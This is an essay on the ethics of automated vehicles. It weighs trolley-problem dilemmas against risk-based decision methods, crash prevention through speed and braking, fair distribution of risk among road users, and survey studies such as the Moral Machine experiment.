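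That is a strong reason to brake in lane if there is one person on each path. With five people ahead and one to the side, the difference in speed isn't enough, because braking in lane would still cause about twice as many expected deaths as swerving. Davnall's argument then depends on what the car doesn't know, such as whether it will skid and who is hidden behind the pedestrian. There may be hidden people on either path, but the danger is probably greater on a pavement, where people step out of shops and nobody expects a car. So the claim that a car should usually brake in a straight line is easier to defend than Davnall's claim that it always should.

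She is more cautious about crashes involving several vehicles. Braking does little to reduce the force of an oncoming truck, and she grants that a car might do better to mount a low kerb and then stop. She also finds no easy answer when a truck is following so closely that braking hard would cause a rear-end collision.

### Goodall's alternative

Goodall had already proposed in 2016 moving discussion of vehicle ethics from trolley problems to risk management, which compares expected harms, as in the example of the car behind the truck. He largely accepted the common complaints about the puzzles but thought their simplifications understandable, because a calculation involving several probabilities and penalties is hard to explain in conversation or a short article.

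Goodall's best argument for including probabilities concerns a design by the engineers Chris Gerdes and Sarah Thornton. Their vehicle would give priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects. Goodall imagines this vehicle facing a likely collision with another car. Accelerating would give it a 1 per cent chance of getting clear, while braking would guarantee a much milder crash. A vehicle that simply obeyed the ranking might accelerate, because only that could avoid a collision with the other car. A sensible ranking of what to avoid can therefore produce reckless driving if it ignores how likely and how severe each collision would be.

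Goodall also expected risk management to be transparent, since investigators could trace a vehicle's calculations after a crash and adjust them. This holds for the kind of software he had in mind, but mostly not for large neural networks.

Goodall acknowledges that expected harm leaves some moral problems unsolved. At the time, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $9.4 million when it compared safety improvements, but nobody thinks that a person may pay $9.4 million and then kill someone. Most people also don't consult the figure when deciding whether to rescue trapped miners. Goodall suggests that the weight given to a life should increase more steeply as death becomes more likely. One simple way is to square each probability. In the worked example, this would raise the chance of death at which braking and swerving are equal from 14 per cent to about 31 per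 cent, because five small risks would count for less against one large one.

He also describes a patent for a car that, when driving between a large truck and a small car, moves closer to the small car to minimise the total danger. Over millions of miles, this would transfer some crashes from truck drivers to the drivers of small cars, without anyone's consent. Total expected harm would look better even though the drivers of small cars would be less safe.

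### Keeling's reply

Keeling argues, in reply to Nyholm and Smids, that if risk management needs moral weights, trolley cases might help to supply them. Nyholm and Smids hold that reasoning about risk is "categorically different" from reasoning about certain outcomes. A risk may never materialise, and it raises questions that do not arise in trolley cases. They suggest that many people would refuse to save five passengers by hitting a pedestrian if the collision were certain to kill him, but might accept a 1 per cent chance of killing him.

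Keeling represents a risky choice as a set of possible worlds. In one, for example, a pedestrian steps into the road, and in another she stays where she is. The vehicle has a credence in each world, which is its degree of belief that this is the actual one. Each outcome also has a utility, a number for its moral value. The vehicle should choose the action that maximises

Σ cr(ωᵢ) u(xᵢ)

where cr(ωᵢ) is its credence in world ωᵢ and u(xᵢ) is the utility of what the action would lead to in that world. If every death has a utility of −1, the worked example gives −0.5 for braking and −0.7 for swerving. This is the same kind of calculation as Goodall's, with bad outcomes counted as negative.

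Trolley cases involve no uncertainty, so only the utilities are left to compare. Keeling argues that such cases help people decide what the utilities should reflect, such as harm, fairness or responsibility. They don't help anyone estimate how likely an outcome is, and he doesn't claim that they do. But he says there is no point in calculating expected utility until somebody has settled what utility is.

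The utilities can matter as much as the estimates. Suppose that steering into someone is k times as bad as failing to stop for someone. Swerving in the worked example then scores −0.7k, and the two options are equal when each of the five has a chance of 0.14k. If k is 2, that chance is 28 per cent instead of 14. Trolley cases could help to narrow k down, although Keeling doesn't suggest this. If people think a car should kill one person to spare five, but not to spare two, then k lies between 2 and 5. That range is wide, but it is enough to settle this example, because at 10 per cent the car should brake for any k within it.

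Stipulating that outcomes are certain helps isolate a single moral factor. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* (2014) asks whether attacking someone directly is intrinsically worse than harming her as a side effect, apart from any difference in the probability of harm. A direct attack is usually much more likely to kill. If the examples included that difference, readers could not tell whether they were objecting to the attack or to the greater danger.

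Nyholm and Smids also complain that trolley cases leave out responsibility. They quote the philosopher Allen Wood, who notes that a real bystander who meddled with the points on a railway would be breaking the law and would be held responsible for any deaths. Keeling has a good answer to this. If a case shows that killing is worse than letting die, the fact that responsibility also matters doesn't refute that conclusion, but only means that the case doesn't provide a complete theory.

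### Whether the weights carry over to risk

Keeling's reply assumes that a weight learned from cases where death is certain will still be right when death is only possible. In *What does matter?*, the legal scholar Barbara Fried (2012) gives a reason to doubt this. Nonconsequentialist philosophers hold that something besides the total of good and bad consequences determines whether an act is permissible. Fried argues that their reliance on trolley cases has produced principles that apply only to trolley cases.

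In these thought experiments, an individual makes a single decision, knows what will happen, and can see who will be harmed. According to Fried, virtually all harm outside crime comes from socially useful activity, such as driving, that puts unidentified people at some risk. In *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2012), she adds that imposing a risk and causing a harm are the same conduct seen at different times. If a driver takes a bend too fast and somebody dies, people call it a killing, though beforehand they would have called the same act a risk. A rule against harming people therefore gives the driver little help in choosing a speed, since he might harm somebody at any speed.

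Fried's approach requires moral weights too. She thinks cost-benefit analysis is the only workable method available for setting standards for risky conduct, and she sets aside what she calls the "very strong possibility" that it depends on policymakers' value judgments. Keeling's formula adds up gains and losses across people, so Fried would count it as a version of this method. Fried and Keeling disagree about whether reactions to trolley cases are a good source for the numbers the method uses.

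Fried suspects that people react to the unusual features of the cases. A reader may object to steering into the pedestrian because she is in plain view and certain to die. If so, the reaction exaggerates how bad it is to steer a 1 per cent risk towards a stranger, and a weight based on it will make the car too reluctant to steer. Fried's explanation is a claim about psychology that she says she believes, rather than a finding. Researchers could test it by changing the probability of death and keeping the rest of a case the same.

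Davnall makes a related argument with one of Fried's examples. A city is deciding whether to build a sports stadium, and there is a small chance that a worker will die. The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed asking first what would be right if all the facts were known, and then what to do about risk. But with the facts known, the city would be choosing between a worker's life and some entertainment, which is not the decision it faces. The real dispute is probably about how much to spend on safety.

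The stadium is also a problem for Keeling's formula. Suppose the city accepts a 1 per cent chance of one death. The formula then implies that the death is less than 100 times as bad as the stadium is good. If the benefits of stadiums add up, it also implies that killing one worker for certain would be acceptable in exchange for 100 stadiums. Many people would approve of building the stadium but reject that trade.

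Keeling could avoid this result by defining outcomes more broadly. He already allows an outcome to include facts about what kind of action was performed, so causing a death that was certain could have a worse utility than causing one that was very unlikely. But trolley cases would then give us only the utility of causing a death that was certain, and a vehicle almost always needs the utility of causing one that was very unlikely. The broader definition can protect the formula from Fried's objection, but it makes trolley cases less useful for setting the formula's utilities.

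### A one per cent chance of killing

Some principles people draw from trolley cases are prohibitions rather than considerations to be weighed. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise a difficulty for absolute prohibitions, which forbid an act whatever the consequences. In their example, as Tarsney describes it in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will start an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You may kill a skier who is trying to murder the people below, but you must never kill an innocent one. You aren't sure whether either skier knows what he is doing.

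Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways of applying an absolute prohibition when an act might break it, and finds a serious problem with each. If the prohibition covers acts with any chance of breaking it, it forbids almost everything, including driving. If it applies only when the agent is certain, it almost never applies. The third option is a threshold, such as a rule that nobody may act if the chance of killing an innocent person is above 10 per cent.

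Thresholds lead to contradictions when risks accumulate. If each of two skiers has a 9 per cent chance of being innocent, the rule allows you to shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17 per cent, so the rule forbids you to shoot both.

The difficulty with risk thresholds is worse for fleets of vehicles. Suppose one journey in ten million kills somebody. Any usable threshold would allow each journey, but a fleet that makes 30 million journeys has about a 95 per cent chance of killing at least one person. Huemer finds the same problem in criminal trials. A court that convicts without absolute certainty will eventually punish an innocent person, so an absolute ban on knowingly punishing the innocent seems to rule out having courts.

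Some absolutists would limit the prohibition to intentional harm, following the doctrine that Foot examined. Huemer replies that people can't be completely certain even of their own intentions, and that the difficulty returns whenever someone intends to harm a person who may or may not be innocent, as with the skiers. Hardly any vehicle designers intend to hit a pedestrian, so the limited prohibition would no longer make driving impossible, but it would also give designers almost no guidance.

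The simplest defence is to give up absolutism. Tarsney reports that Aboodi and colleagues criticised Jackson and Smith for concentrating on absolutism, since few secular philosophers who believe in moral constraints think them absolute. If killing has a very large but finite weight, a 1 per cent chance of killing has a hundredth of that weight, and the contradiction disappears. Tarsney objects that this abandons most of what was distinctive about constraints. That may matter to a philosopher who wants a constraint to hold however large the benefits of breaking it, but it matters less to an engineer, who needs a way to compare two paths.

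Tarsney prefers to defend a threshold, and tries to show that it need not be arbitrary. In his main example, you have a ticket for a football match but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise is infinitely good and breaking one is infinitely bad. If you made no promise, the match is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. If there is a 50 per cent chance that you promised, each option has a 50 per cent chance of being worth at least 20. Painting "stochastically dominates" the match, which means that it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. If the chance that you promised falls to 49 per cent, painting no longer dominates, because the match now has a 51 per cent chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only a 49 per cent chance, so the threshold is 50 per cent.

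If braking is certainly permissible, the same reasoning would forbid a swerve with a 70 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian, but not one with a 1 per cent chance or even a 49 per cent chance. Tarsney concedes that a threshold this high looks too lenient for serious wrongs such as punishing the innocent, and that a stricter one would need some other justification.

To deal with the two skiers, he proposes judging each choice separately, so that you may shoot both if you may shoot each. He counts choices by what a person can control independently. He accepts the odd result that you may kill both skiers with a single bullet if you could also have shot them one at a time, but not if the single bullet is your only option. A manufacturer that installs one rule in a whole fleet seems to be like someone whose only option is the single bullet, because it can't decide each crash separately. Its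 single choice is almost certain to lead to somebody's death, so on this account a threshold might forbid it from releasing any driving software, however safe.

Other defenders make risk part of the moral principle itself. Seth Lazar argues that how wrong a risky killing is depends partly on the probabilities the agent sincerely and sanely believed in. Martin Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024), thinks that earlier attempts to explain a right not to be put at risk concentrated too much on rights, and he distinguishes two ways of understanding risk itself. On either Lazar's or Smith's approach, philosophers have to consider risky acts directly, instead of judging a case of certain death and scaling the verdict down for a risk of death.

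Philosophers can include uncertainty in invented cases. Jackson and Smith's skiers are as contrived as Foot's tram, but the example works because the reader doesn't know whether the skiers are innocent. A dilemma about a driverless vehicle could likewise include a 1 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian. The reader would still have an exact probability, whereas a real vehicle might only be able to estimate that the chance was between 0.5 and 5 per cent.

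## Do the puzzles leave out the choices that reduce risk?

Adding probabilities to a driverless dilemma makes it more realistic, but the story usually still starts too late to include the choices that prevent crashes. By the time a child appears, people have already decided how fast the car drives, how well it brakes and whether it slows down where its view is blocked. Critics object that a case about the last second cannot show what those earlier choices are worth.

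In Goodall's tunnel case, braking can't stop the car in time or slow it enough for the child to survive. Other dilemmas need even more stipulations. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) lists what people have to accept in a typical one: the car is driving at an unsafe speed in view of a pedestrian crossing, its brakes are failing, it has no other way to stop, and the pedestrians stay where they are as if paralysed.

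When Awad and his co-authors built the Moral Machine, they deliberately left out the option to drive slower because it would have given respondents a completely satisfying answer and let them avoid the hard choice. That makes sense in a study of how people rank victims, and the team acknowledges that safe driving and appropriate speed are critically important to the wider debate. But as a result, the 40 million responses don't show how much people value slowing down.

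Making harm unavoidable may also change people's answers. Berman and Kupor (2020) found that people sometimes reject a trade-off when they can avoid doing any harm, but favor the same trade-off when they have to do some harm. People's judgments about a car that can no longer stop may therefore be a poor guide for an engineer who could still make sure it stops.

### A pedestrian 20 metres ahead

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 20 metres in front of a car. The driver or software takes one second to react, and the brakes then slow the car at 7 metres per second squared. A car travelling at v metres per second covers v metres before it starts to brake and another v²/14 metres before it stops.

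| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 8.3 m | 5.0 m | 13.3 m | Stops with nearly 7 m to spare |
| 40 km/h | 11.1 m | 8.8 m | 19.9 m | Just stops |
| 50 km/h | 13.9 m | 13.8 m | 27.7 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 37 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 16.7 m | 19.8 m | 36.5 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 55 km/h |

A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour avoids the collision, but one travelling at 50 hits at 37. The faster car has only 6 metres left when it starts braking, and a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres before it stops.

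Hussain and colleagues (2019) combined earlier studies of pedestrian crashes and estimated that the risk of death is 5 per cent at an impact speed of 30 kilometres an hour, 10 per cent at 37 and 50 per cent at 59. The pedestrian in the example would therefore have about a 10 per cent chance of dying if the car had been travelling at 50, and roughly a 40 per cent chance if it had been travelling at 60. These are averages, and an elderly pedestrian would be in more danger.

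Quicker reactions also help. If the car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour began to brake after half a second instead of one second, it would hit the pedestrian at about 11.

Many ordinary cars have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. In 2022 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared cars that had a version able to detect pedestrians with cars that had none. The equipped cars had about 27 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians, and about 30 per cent fewer that caused injury. She found no evidence of a benefit in the dark without street lighting, on roads with a speed limit of 50 miles an hour or more, or when the car was turning. These results, obtained without ranking victims, suggest where engineers could prevent more deaths.

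Prevention cannot remove every emergency. Even at 30 kilometres an hour, the car in the example could not stop for someone who stepped out 10 metres ahead, and would hit them at about 24 kilometres an hour. *What About Applied Fairness?*, which favours prevention, acknowledges that hardware failures, earthquakes and other people's actions can create deadly situations the car cannot control. It recommends studying which circumstances lead to them. An engineer could use a dilemma this way, by asking what would have had to be different ten seconds earlier for the car to have a harmless option.

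### How much a rule for dilemmas could save

If a country had 40,000 road deaths a year, which is close to the American figure, and one in 1,000 resulted from a forced choice between victims, forced choices would cause 40 deaths a year. A rule that saved half of those victims would save 20 lives a year, while measures that cut all road deaths by 5 per cent would save 2,000. For the rule to save as many lives, forced choices would have to cause one road death in ten.

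The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and there seems to be no published estimate to replace it. Awad and colleagues say the assumptions behind these dilemmas are extremely improbable but give no number. An investigator would have to examine about 3,000 road deaths and find no forced choices among them to be 95 per cent confident that the true share was below one in 1,000. Gaps in crash reports would make this difficult.

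The comparison shows which work should come first, but a rule for dilemmas would still be worth having if it saved 20 lives, cost little, and didn't cause other deaths through false alarms. Awad and colleagues add that a single crash of this kind could badly damage public trust, since the few crashes involving automated vehicles have received far more coverage than ordinary ones. If people then refused to use safer cars, many more than 20 might die.

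However, the same worry is a reason to talk more about prevention. CNRS News, published by France's national research centre, points out that buyers may focus on relative risk (how likely they are to be the victim if there is an accident) and overlook absolute risk (how likely they are to have an accident at all). Suppose 100 people a year die in crashes and half are passengers. If automated cars prevented 90 of these deaths and the remaining 10 victims were all passengers, passenger deaths would still fall from 50 to 10. Someone who has only heard that the car might sacrifice its passenger could easily miss this.

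### Crossings, left turns and a slow cyclist

Himmelreich doubts that a car unable to avoid a crash would still have enough control to choose a victim, and he wants philosophers to pay more attention to everyday driving. In the World Economic Forum's *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, he recalls that the engineers he joined at Stanford University spent their meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk. He had expected to discuss whether a car should save its passengers or pedestrians.

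Himmelreich gives two reasons why slowing down is harder than it sounds. A human driver can do it by feel, but engineers have to decide how much the car should slow, and the right amount depends on whether another car is close behind and how likely pedestrians are at that hour. He also writes that "Algorithms become policy," because the engineers' decision applies to every car that runs the software.

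Under such a policy, a car might cover the last 50 metres before a crossing at 30 kilometres an hour instead of 50, which adds 2.4 seconds to the trip. If a pedestrian steps out as in the earlier example, the slower car stops, while the faster one hits her and has a one in ten chance of killing her. If this happens once in every million approaches, the fleet loses about 280 days of travel time for each life it saves, counting one person per car. If it happens once in every 100 million approaches, the loss is about 76 years per life saved.

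Most people would surely accept 280 days of delay. They might disagree about 76 years, which is about as long as a life but would be spread across thousands of people who would hardly notice it. The answer depends on how often pedestrians step out, which researchers can measure, and on how much delay a life is worth, which is a moral question. Trolley cases raise neither question because they don't involve delay.

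Left turns across oncoming traffic involve a similar compromise, because a car that waits for a larger gap is less likely to cause a crash but holds up everyone behind it. Himmelreich also mentions fuel use, noise and pollution, which small changes in acceleration and braking can affect when millions of cars make them.

Engineers can't avoid these decisions by having the software copy human drivers. Himmelreich cites researchers in Portland, Oregon, who found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones, and that black pedestrians waited a third longer. The law can also encourage unfair driving. American courts base compensation for a death partly on the victim's lost income, so a manufacturer could save money by making its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones.

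Himmelreich concludes that people who disagree about values need a political process for agreeing on rules, rather than one person's verdict on a dilemma. That seems right, but it applies to crossings as much as to unavoidable crashes. The better reason to prefer his examples is that they occur constantly and the car's speed can still be chosen.

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists online about one such situation. They had contacted 35 people, starting with their own professional networks. Twelve of the interviewees were academics and six worked in industry. Seven were based in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel. Their fields included motion planning, ethics, law and traffic psychology.

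The interviewees first explained which factors should guide how an automated vehicle plans a manoeuvre. The researchers sorted the answers into thirteen kinds of reasons, including safety, obeying the law, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local driving customs. One interviewee said that a car might never move if it had to avoid all risk.

They then watched a video of a car taking a commuter to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed, on a road where a solid double yellow line prohibits overtaking. The opposite lane is empty for the moment, but no safe place to pass is in sight. The car can stay behind the cyclist or overtake illegally.

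Only one interviewee, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said the car should stay behind. Several said it should overtake, arguing that a slow car could disrupt the traffic behind it and create new risks, and that cyclists dislike having a car close behind them. Some expected the human driver to lose patience and take over. Interviewees cited safety both as a reason not to cross the line and as a reason not to hold up traffic.

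The researchers asked what the road users would do next, and only some interviewees volunteered an opinion about what the car should do, so this wasn't a vote of seventeen to one. The guidelines that Suryana and colleagues draw from the interviews would let a car depart from the letter of the law for efficiency or comfort, provided that safety is "fully maintained". But pulling into the opposite lane nearly always adds some risk, so a designer would still have to make the hardest decision, which is how much risk is acceptable.

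The cyclist video also presents an invented case, with an important meeting added to make the choice harder. Unlike the tunnel case, it begins while the car can still avoid harming anyone.

### Bull bars

Defenders of the dilemmas can agree with all this and still argue that reducing risk is only part of a designer's job. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan accept that automated cars ought to save lives, but argue that a car designed only to avoid crashes has no way to choose when every available path is likely to kill someone.

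By itself, that argument has limited force, because Goodall's formula can rank the paths even when all of them are bad. The comparison with bull bars, strong frames that some owners fit to the front of a vehicle to protect it in collisions, is more persuasive. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, point out that many regulators banned bull bars because they did disproportionate harm to pedestrians and to people in other vehicles. Fitting a bull bar changes who gets hurt, even though the bar makes no decisions. The researchers argue that driving software can also change who gets hurt, through small patterns in how it drives that nobody would notice on a single journey.

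There is good evidence that bull bars harm pedestrians. Transport Victoria, part of an Australian state government, says that fitting one halves the "pedestrian survival factor". In computer simulations of a vehicle hitting an adult, a bull bar raised the speed at which the head struck the vehicle by an average of 23 per cent.

It is less clear that bull bars protect passengers. Transport Victoria recommends them only to people who drive mostly in rural areas where they are likely to hit an animal, or who often drive off-road. There, a bull bar can protect the cooling system and keep people from being stranded. Streetsblog USA's *Outlawed abroad killer bull bars are the hot fashion accessory* (2018) warns that they can also endanger a vehicle's own occupants, because manufacturers design the front to crumple and absorb the force of a crash. In a city, bull bars may therefore be worse for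 everyone, and banning them there would not sacrifice one group for another.

A better design can sometimes remove the conflict. In Australian tests, steel bull bars were much more hazardous to pedestrians than the vehicle fronts they were attached to, but some polymer bars were less hazardous than the vehicle fronts.

The height of a car's bonnet raises a similar issue today. According to the motoring website The Autopian, the European Transport Safety Council found that a pedestrian or cyclist hit by a car with a bonnet 90 centimetres high has a 30 per cent greater risk of fatal injury than one hit by a car with a bonnet 80 centimetres high. Regulators can measure the injuries that bonnets and bull bars cause and judge whether the benefits to owners justify them, without having to ask whom a car should hit.

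### Sharing out the deaths that remain

Bonnefon and colleagues imagine one car whose crashes kill two pedestrians for every passenger, and another whose crashes kill seven, and ask whether society would accept the difference. Answering that question requires the total deaths as well as the ratios. Over the same distance, the first car might kill 100 passengers and 200 pedestrians, and the second 10 passengers and 70 pedestrians. The second car would then be safer for both groups, despite its higher ratio of pedestrian to passenger deaths.

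Awad and colleagues give a better example, in which the totals are equal:

| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Each program would prevent 80 deaths, and neither would leave passengers or cyclists worse off than they are with conventional cars. Program A cuts passenger deaths by 81 per cent and cyclist deaths by 75 per cent. Program B cuts passenger deaths by 99 per cent but cyclist deaths by only 5 per cent. An engineer who wanted only to minimise deaths would have no reason to prefer either program, although many people would think Program B unfair.

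In Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI*, Patrick Lin says it might be reasonable to expect those who introduce a new risk, such as a robot car, to bear the brunt of it. That principle would favour A, and the choice is easy when both programs kill the same number of people. But suppose engineers improved Program B until it killed one passenger and 15 cyclists. It would then kill four fewer people than A but three times as many cyclists, and Lin's principle doesn't specify how many additional deaths to accept for the sake of fairness.

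Awad and colleagues trace such differences to small choices about where a car drives in its lane. In their example, an automated vehicle travels between a truck and a cyclist, so moving away from one means moving towards the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet makes 100 million such passes a year and that each car has 3 metres of space to divide between the two sides. Suppose also that every extra half metre on one side halves the chance of a fatal collision on that side, and that a collision with the cyclist kills the cyclist, while one with the truck kills the car's passenger.

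| Gap to cyclist | Gap to truck | Cyclists killed | Passengers killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 2.00 m | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 1.50 m | 1.50 m | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 1.75 m | 1.25 m | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 2.00 m | 1.00 m | 2 | 4 | 6 |

On any one pass, the chance of a death is less than one in ten million, and nobody watching a single car could tell that its position mattered. Over a year, moving from the first position to the third saves more than three lives. If the car then moves another 25 centimetres away from the cyclist, about 1.4 more passengers die for each cyclist saved. Whether it should make that second move depends on whether a cyclist's death ought to count for more than a passenger's, perhaps because cyclists endanger other people so little.

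Besides adjusting the car's lane position, the designers could have it drop back until the truck has gone. This would delay the car by a few seconds and prevent nearly all of these deaths. Reducing risk also needn't conflict with sharing it fairly. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), for example, taking risk into account when choosing a path lowered the risk to all road users.

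### Rescue or replacement

Rahwan says in Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem* that people who dismiss the dilemmas as rare miss the point, because the trolley problem is an abstraction that captures the presence of trade-offs. The lane example supports him on the presence of trade-offs, since a car has to drive somewhere in its lane and its designers will therefore distribute risk whether they mean to or not.

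The case for using the dilemmas as a source of answers is much weaker. To choose between the positions in the table, designers need crash data and a view about how to weigh cyclists against passengers. Trolley cases provide no crash data, and the weights they suggest may not apply to tiny risks. Awad and colleagues concede that answers to the original dilemma "do not solve its statistical version", but call them a useful starting point for experiments on that version.

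Bonnefon and colleagues also defend stylised dilemmas by arguing that the public can't object to trade-offs it doesn't understand, and that a dilemma makes them clear to anybody. This is a good reason to introduce the subject with a dilemma. It would also be a good reason to ask people's opinions through dilemmas if the statistical question were too difficult for them.

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, put the statistical question to people directly. Participants in Germany saw a picture of a self-driving car between two other road users and could move it sideways to any of 99 positions. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. The middle position made a collision least likely, and the risk rose faster and faster as the car moved towards either side. Each participant judged one of 29 versions, which differed in the number of people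 in the other vehicles, whether one road user was a cyclist, and whether the participant was asked to imagine being inside the self-driving car.

On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, even though this made a collision more likely. With five people on one side and one on the other, they moved it by about nine of the 99 positions. Krügel and Uhl rightly present this as a departure from simply avoiding accidents, but it may also minimise expected deaths, since hitting the fuller car would kill more people. Participants also gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant, although an accident would be equally fatal to both.

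Participants who imagined themselves in the self-driving car chose much the same positions as those who did not. They accepted a slightly higher risk to themselves to protect a larger group. In the earlier surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, where the passenger's death was certain, people preferred to ride in a car that would protect them. This difference gives some support to Fried's suspicion that certainty itself affects people's reactions, but the surveys also differed in other ways, and it is easy to accept a risk that is only imaginary.

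Researchers can therefore ask the public about risk without first turning it into a choice between certain deaths, though this isn't easy. Of the 4,104 people who began the survey, only 1,807 answered both comprehension questions, and Krügel and Uhl excluded the rest. Participants also had no way to slow the car down, so the survey can't show how much delay they would have accepted to make both collisions less likely.

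## Can people's answers to dilemmas serve as a specification or a test?

Krügel and Uhl asked people about small risks, but most researchers who have surveyed the public about automated vehicles have asked about deaths that are certain to happen. Some computer scientists have since used the answers to specify how a vehicle should behave, or to test whether it behaves that way. Whether the answers are good enough for these uses depends largely on how the researchers obtained them.

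### The 2016 surveys

Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys in 2015 and published the results the following year. They paid 1,928 Americans 25 cents each to take part through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money.

In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants also rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. In the second survey, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved.

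Participants were less enthusiastic about owning such a car. When they imagined riding in it with a relative, their median likelihood of buying the car was 19 out of 100 if it minimised casualties and 50 if it protected its passengers. In another survey, people divided 100 points among several kinds of software. Software that would kill the car's passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

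Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone would like others to buy the self-sacrificing car. A government could require such cars by law, but participants disliked that too. Their median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with one. The researchers warned that the law might lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology.

If people would refuse to buy automated vehicles, the arithmetic strongly supports the warning. As before, the assumptions are 40,000 road deaths a year and a rule for dilemmas that prevents 20 of them. If automated vehicles could prevent 90 per cent of road deaths, delaying their full adoption by a single day would lead to about 99 more deaths, nearly as many as the rule would prevent in five years.

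But the surveys are weak evidence that people would refuse to buy such a car. Nobody could buy one in 2015, and participants had to picture their own deaths, or a relative's, before they answered. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledged that the answers came at the very beginning of a new public issue and might not last.

### Forty million decisions

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by more than two million visitors to a website. In each session, a visitor saw 13 crashes in which a car could stay on course or swerve, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. The scenarios varied nine factors: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, young or old, legal crossing or jaywalking, high or low social status, fit or less fit, women or men, pedestrians or passengers, and staying on course or swerving.

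Each scenario varied several factors at once, so the researchers had to separate their effects. For age, they subtracted the probability that people spared the old characters from the probability that they spared the young ones, averaging over the other factors. This difference is called an average marginal component effect. Suppose people spare the young in 70 per cent of dilemmas where the car has to swerve to do so, and in 80 per cent of those where it only has to stay on course. If the two kinds of dilemma are equally common, people spare the young 75 per cent of the time and the old 25 per cent, so the effect is 0.50.

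The actual effect of age was 0.49, so people spared the old in about a quarter of these choices. We can't tell from this average who disagreed with whom. Three-quarters of the visitors may have always spared the young and the rest always spared the old, or every visitor may have spared the young three times out of four. The effect also depends on the mix of scenarios. If nine out of ten dilemmas in the invented example had required a swerve, the effect would have been 0.42, even if everyone's views had stayed the same.

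Visitors most strongly preferred sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They showed weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and pedestrians. Among the 492,921 who gave details about themselves, preferences varied slightly in strength, but not in direction, between men and women, rich and poor, and religious and non-religious people. Countries differed more, with a weaker preference for the young in a group that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

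With so many decisions, the standard error for age was only 0.0008. Treating the estimate as society's opinion would be false precision, because participants chose to visit the website, and having more volunteers doesn't make them more typical.

Awad and colleagues said that the three strongest preferences might be "essential building blocks for machine ethics", or at least topics for policymakers to consider, but they didn't say that policymakers must follow the majority. German guidelines already rejected distinctions by age. The researchers advised any government that did the same to prepare an explanation, because a "strong backlash" would inevitably follow when a car sacrificed children. In Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, they wrote that the preferences people report need not make "wise or just policy".

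LaCroix recounts that Awad had described the project as purely descriptive, but that Awad and two other team members, Dsouza and Rahwan, soon helped to propose a system that would use the Moral Machine data to settle ethical dilemmas by a kind of vote. That proposal comes close to using people's answers as a specification.

### Adding a third answer

The Moral Machine was a forced-choice survey, so respondents could not say that the car should ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered with 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in Britain, samples that roughly matched each country's population. Half had to say which of two kinds of people a car should kill to save the other. The rest could also answer that the car should treat both equally.

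People who had to choose whom to save answered much like visitors to the Moral Machine. For example, 87.7 per cent of them saved women rather than men. But among people who could also choose equal treatment, 97.9 per cent said that the car should treat men and women equally. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

Someone who thinks sex shouldn't matter still has to pick an option in a forced choice, and may fall back on a slight leaning or an old habit of courtesy. If most people lean the same way, the result looks like strong public demand for something hardly anyone wants. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if a survey made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might reveal racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people wanted racist cars on the road.

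In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording of the new third option, which, unlike the first two, did not mention killing. They suggested that an equally accurate wording would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive.

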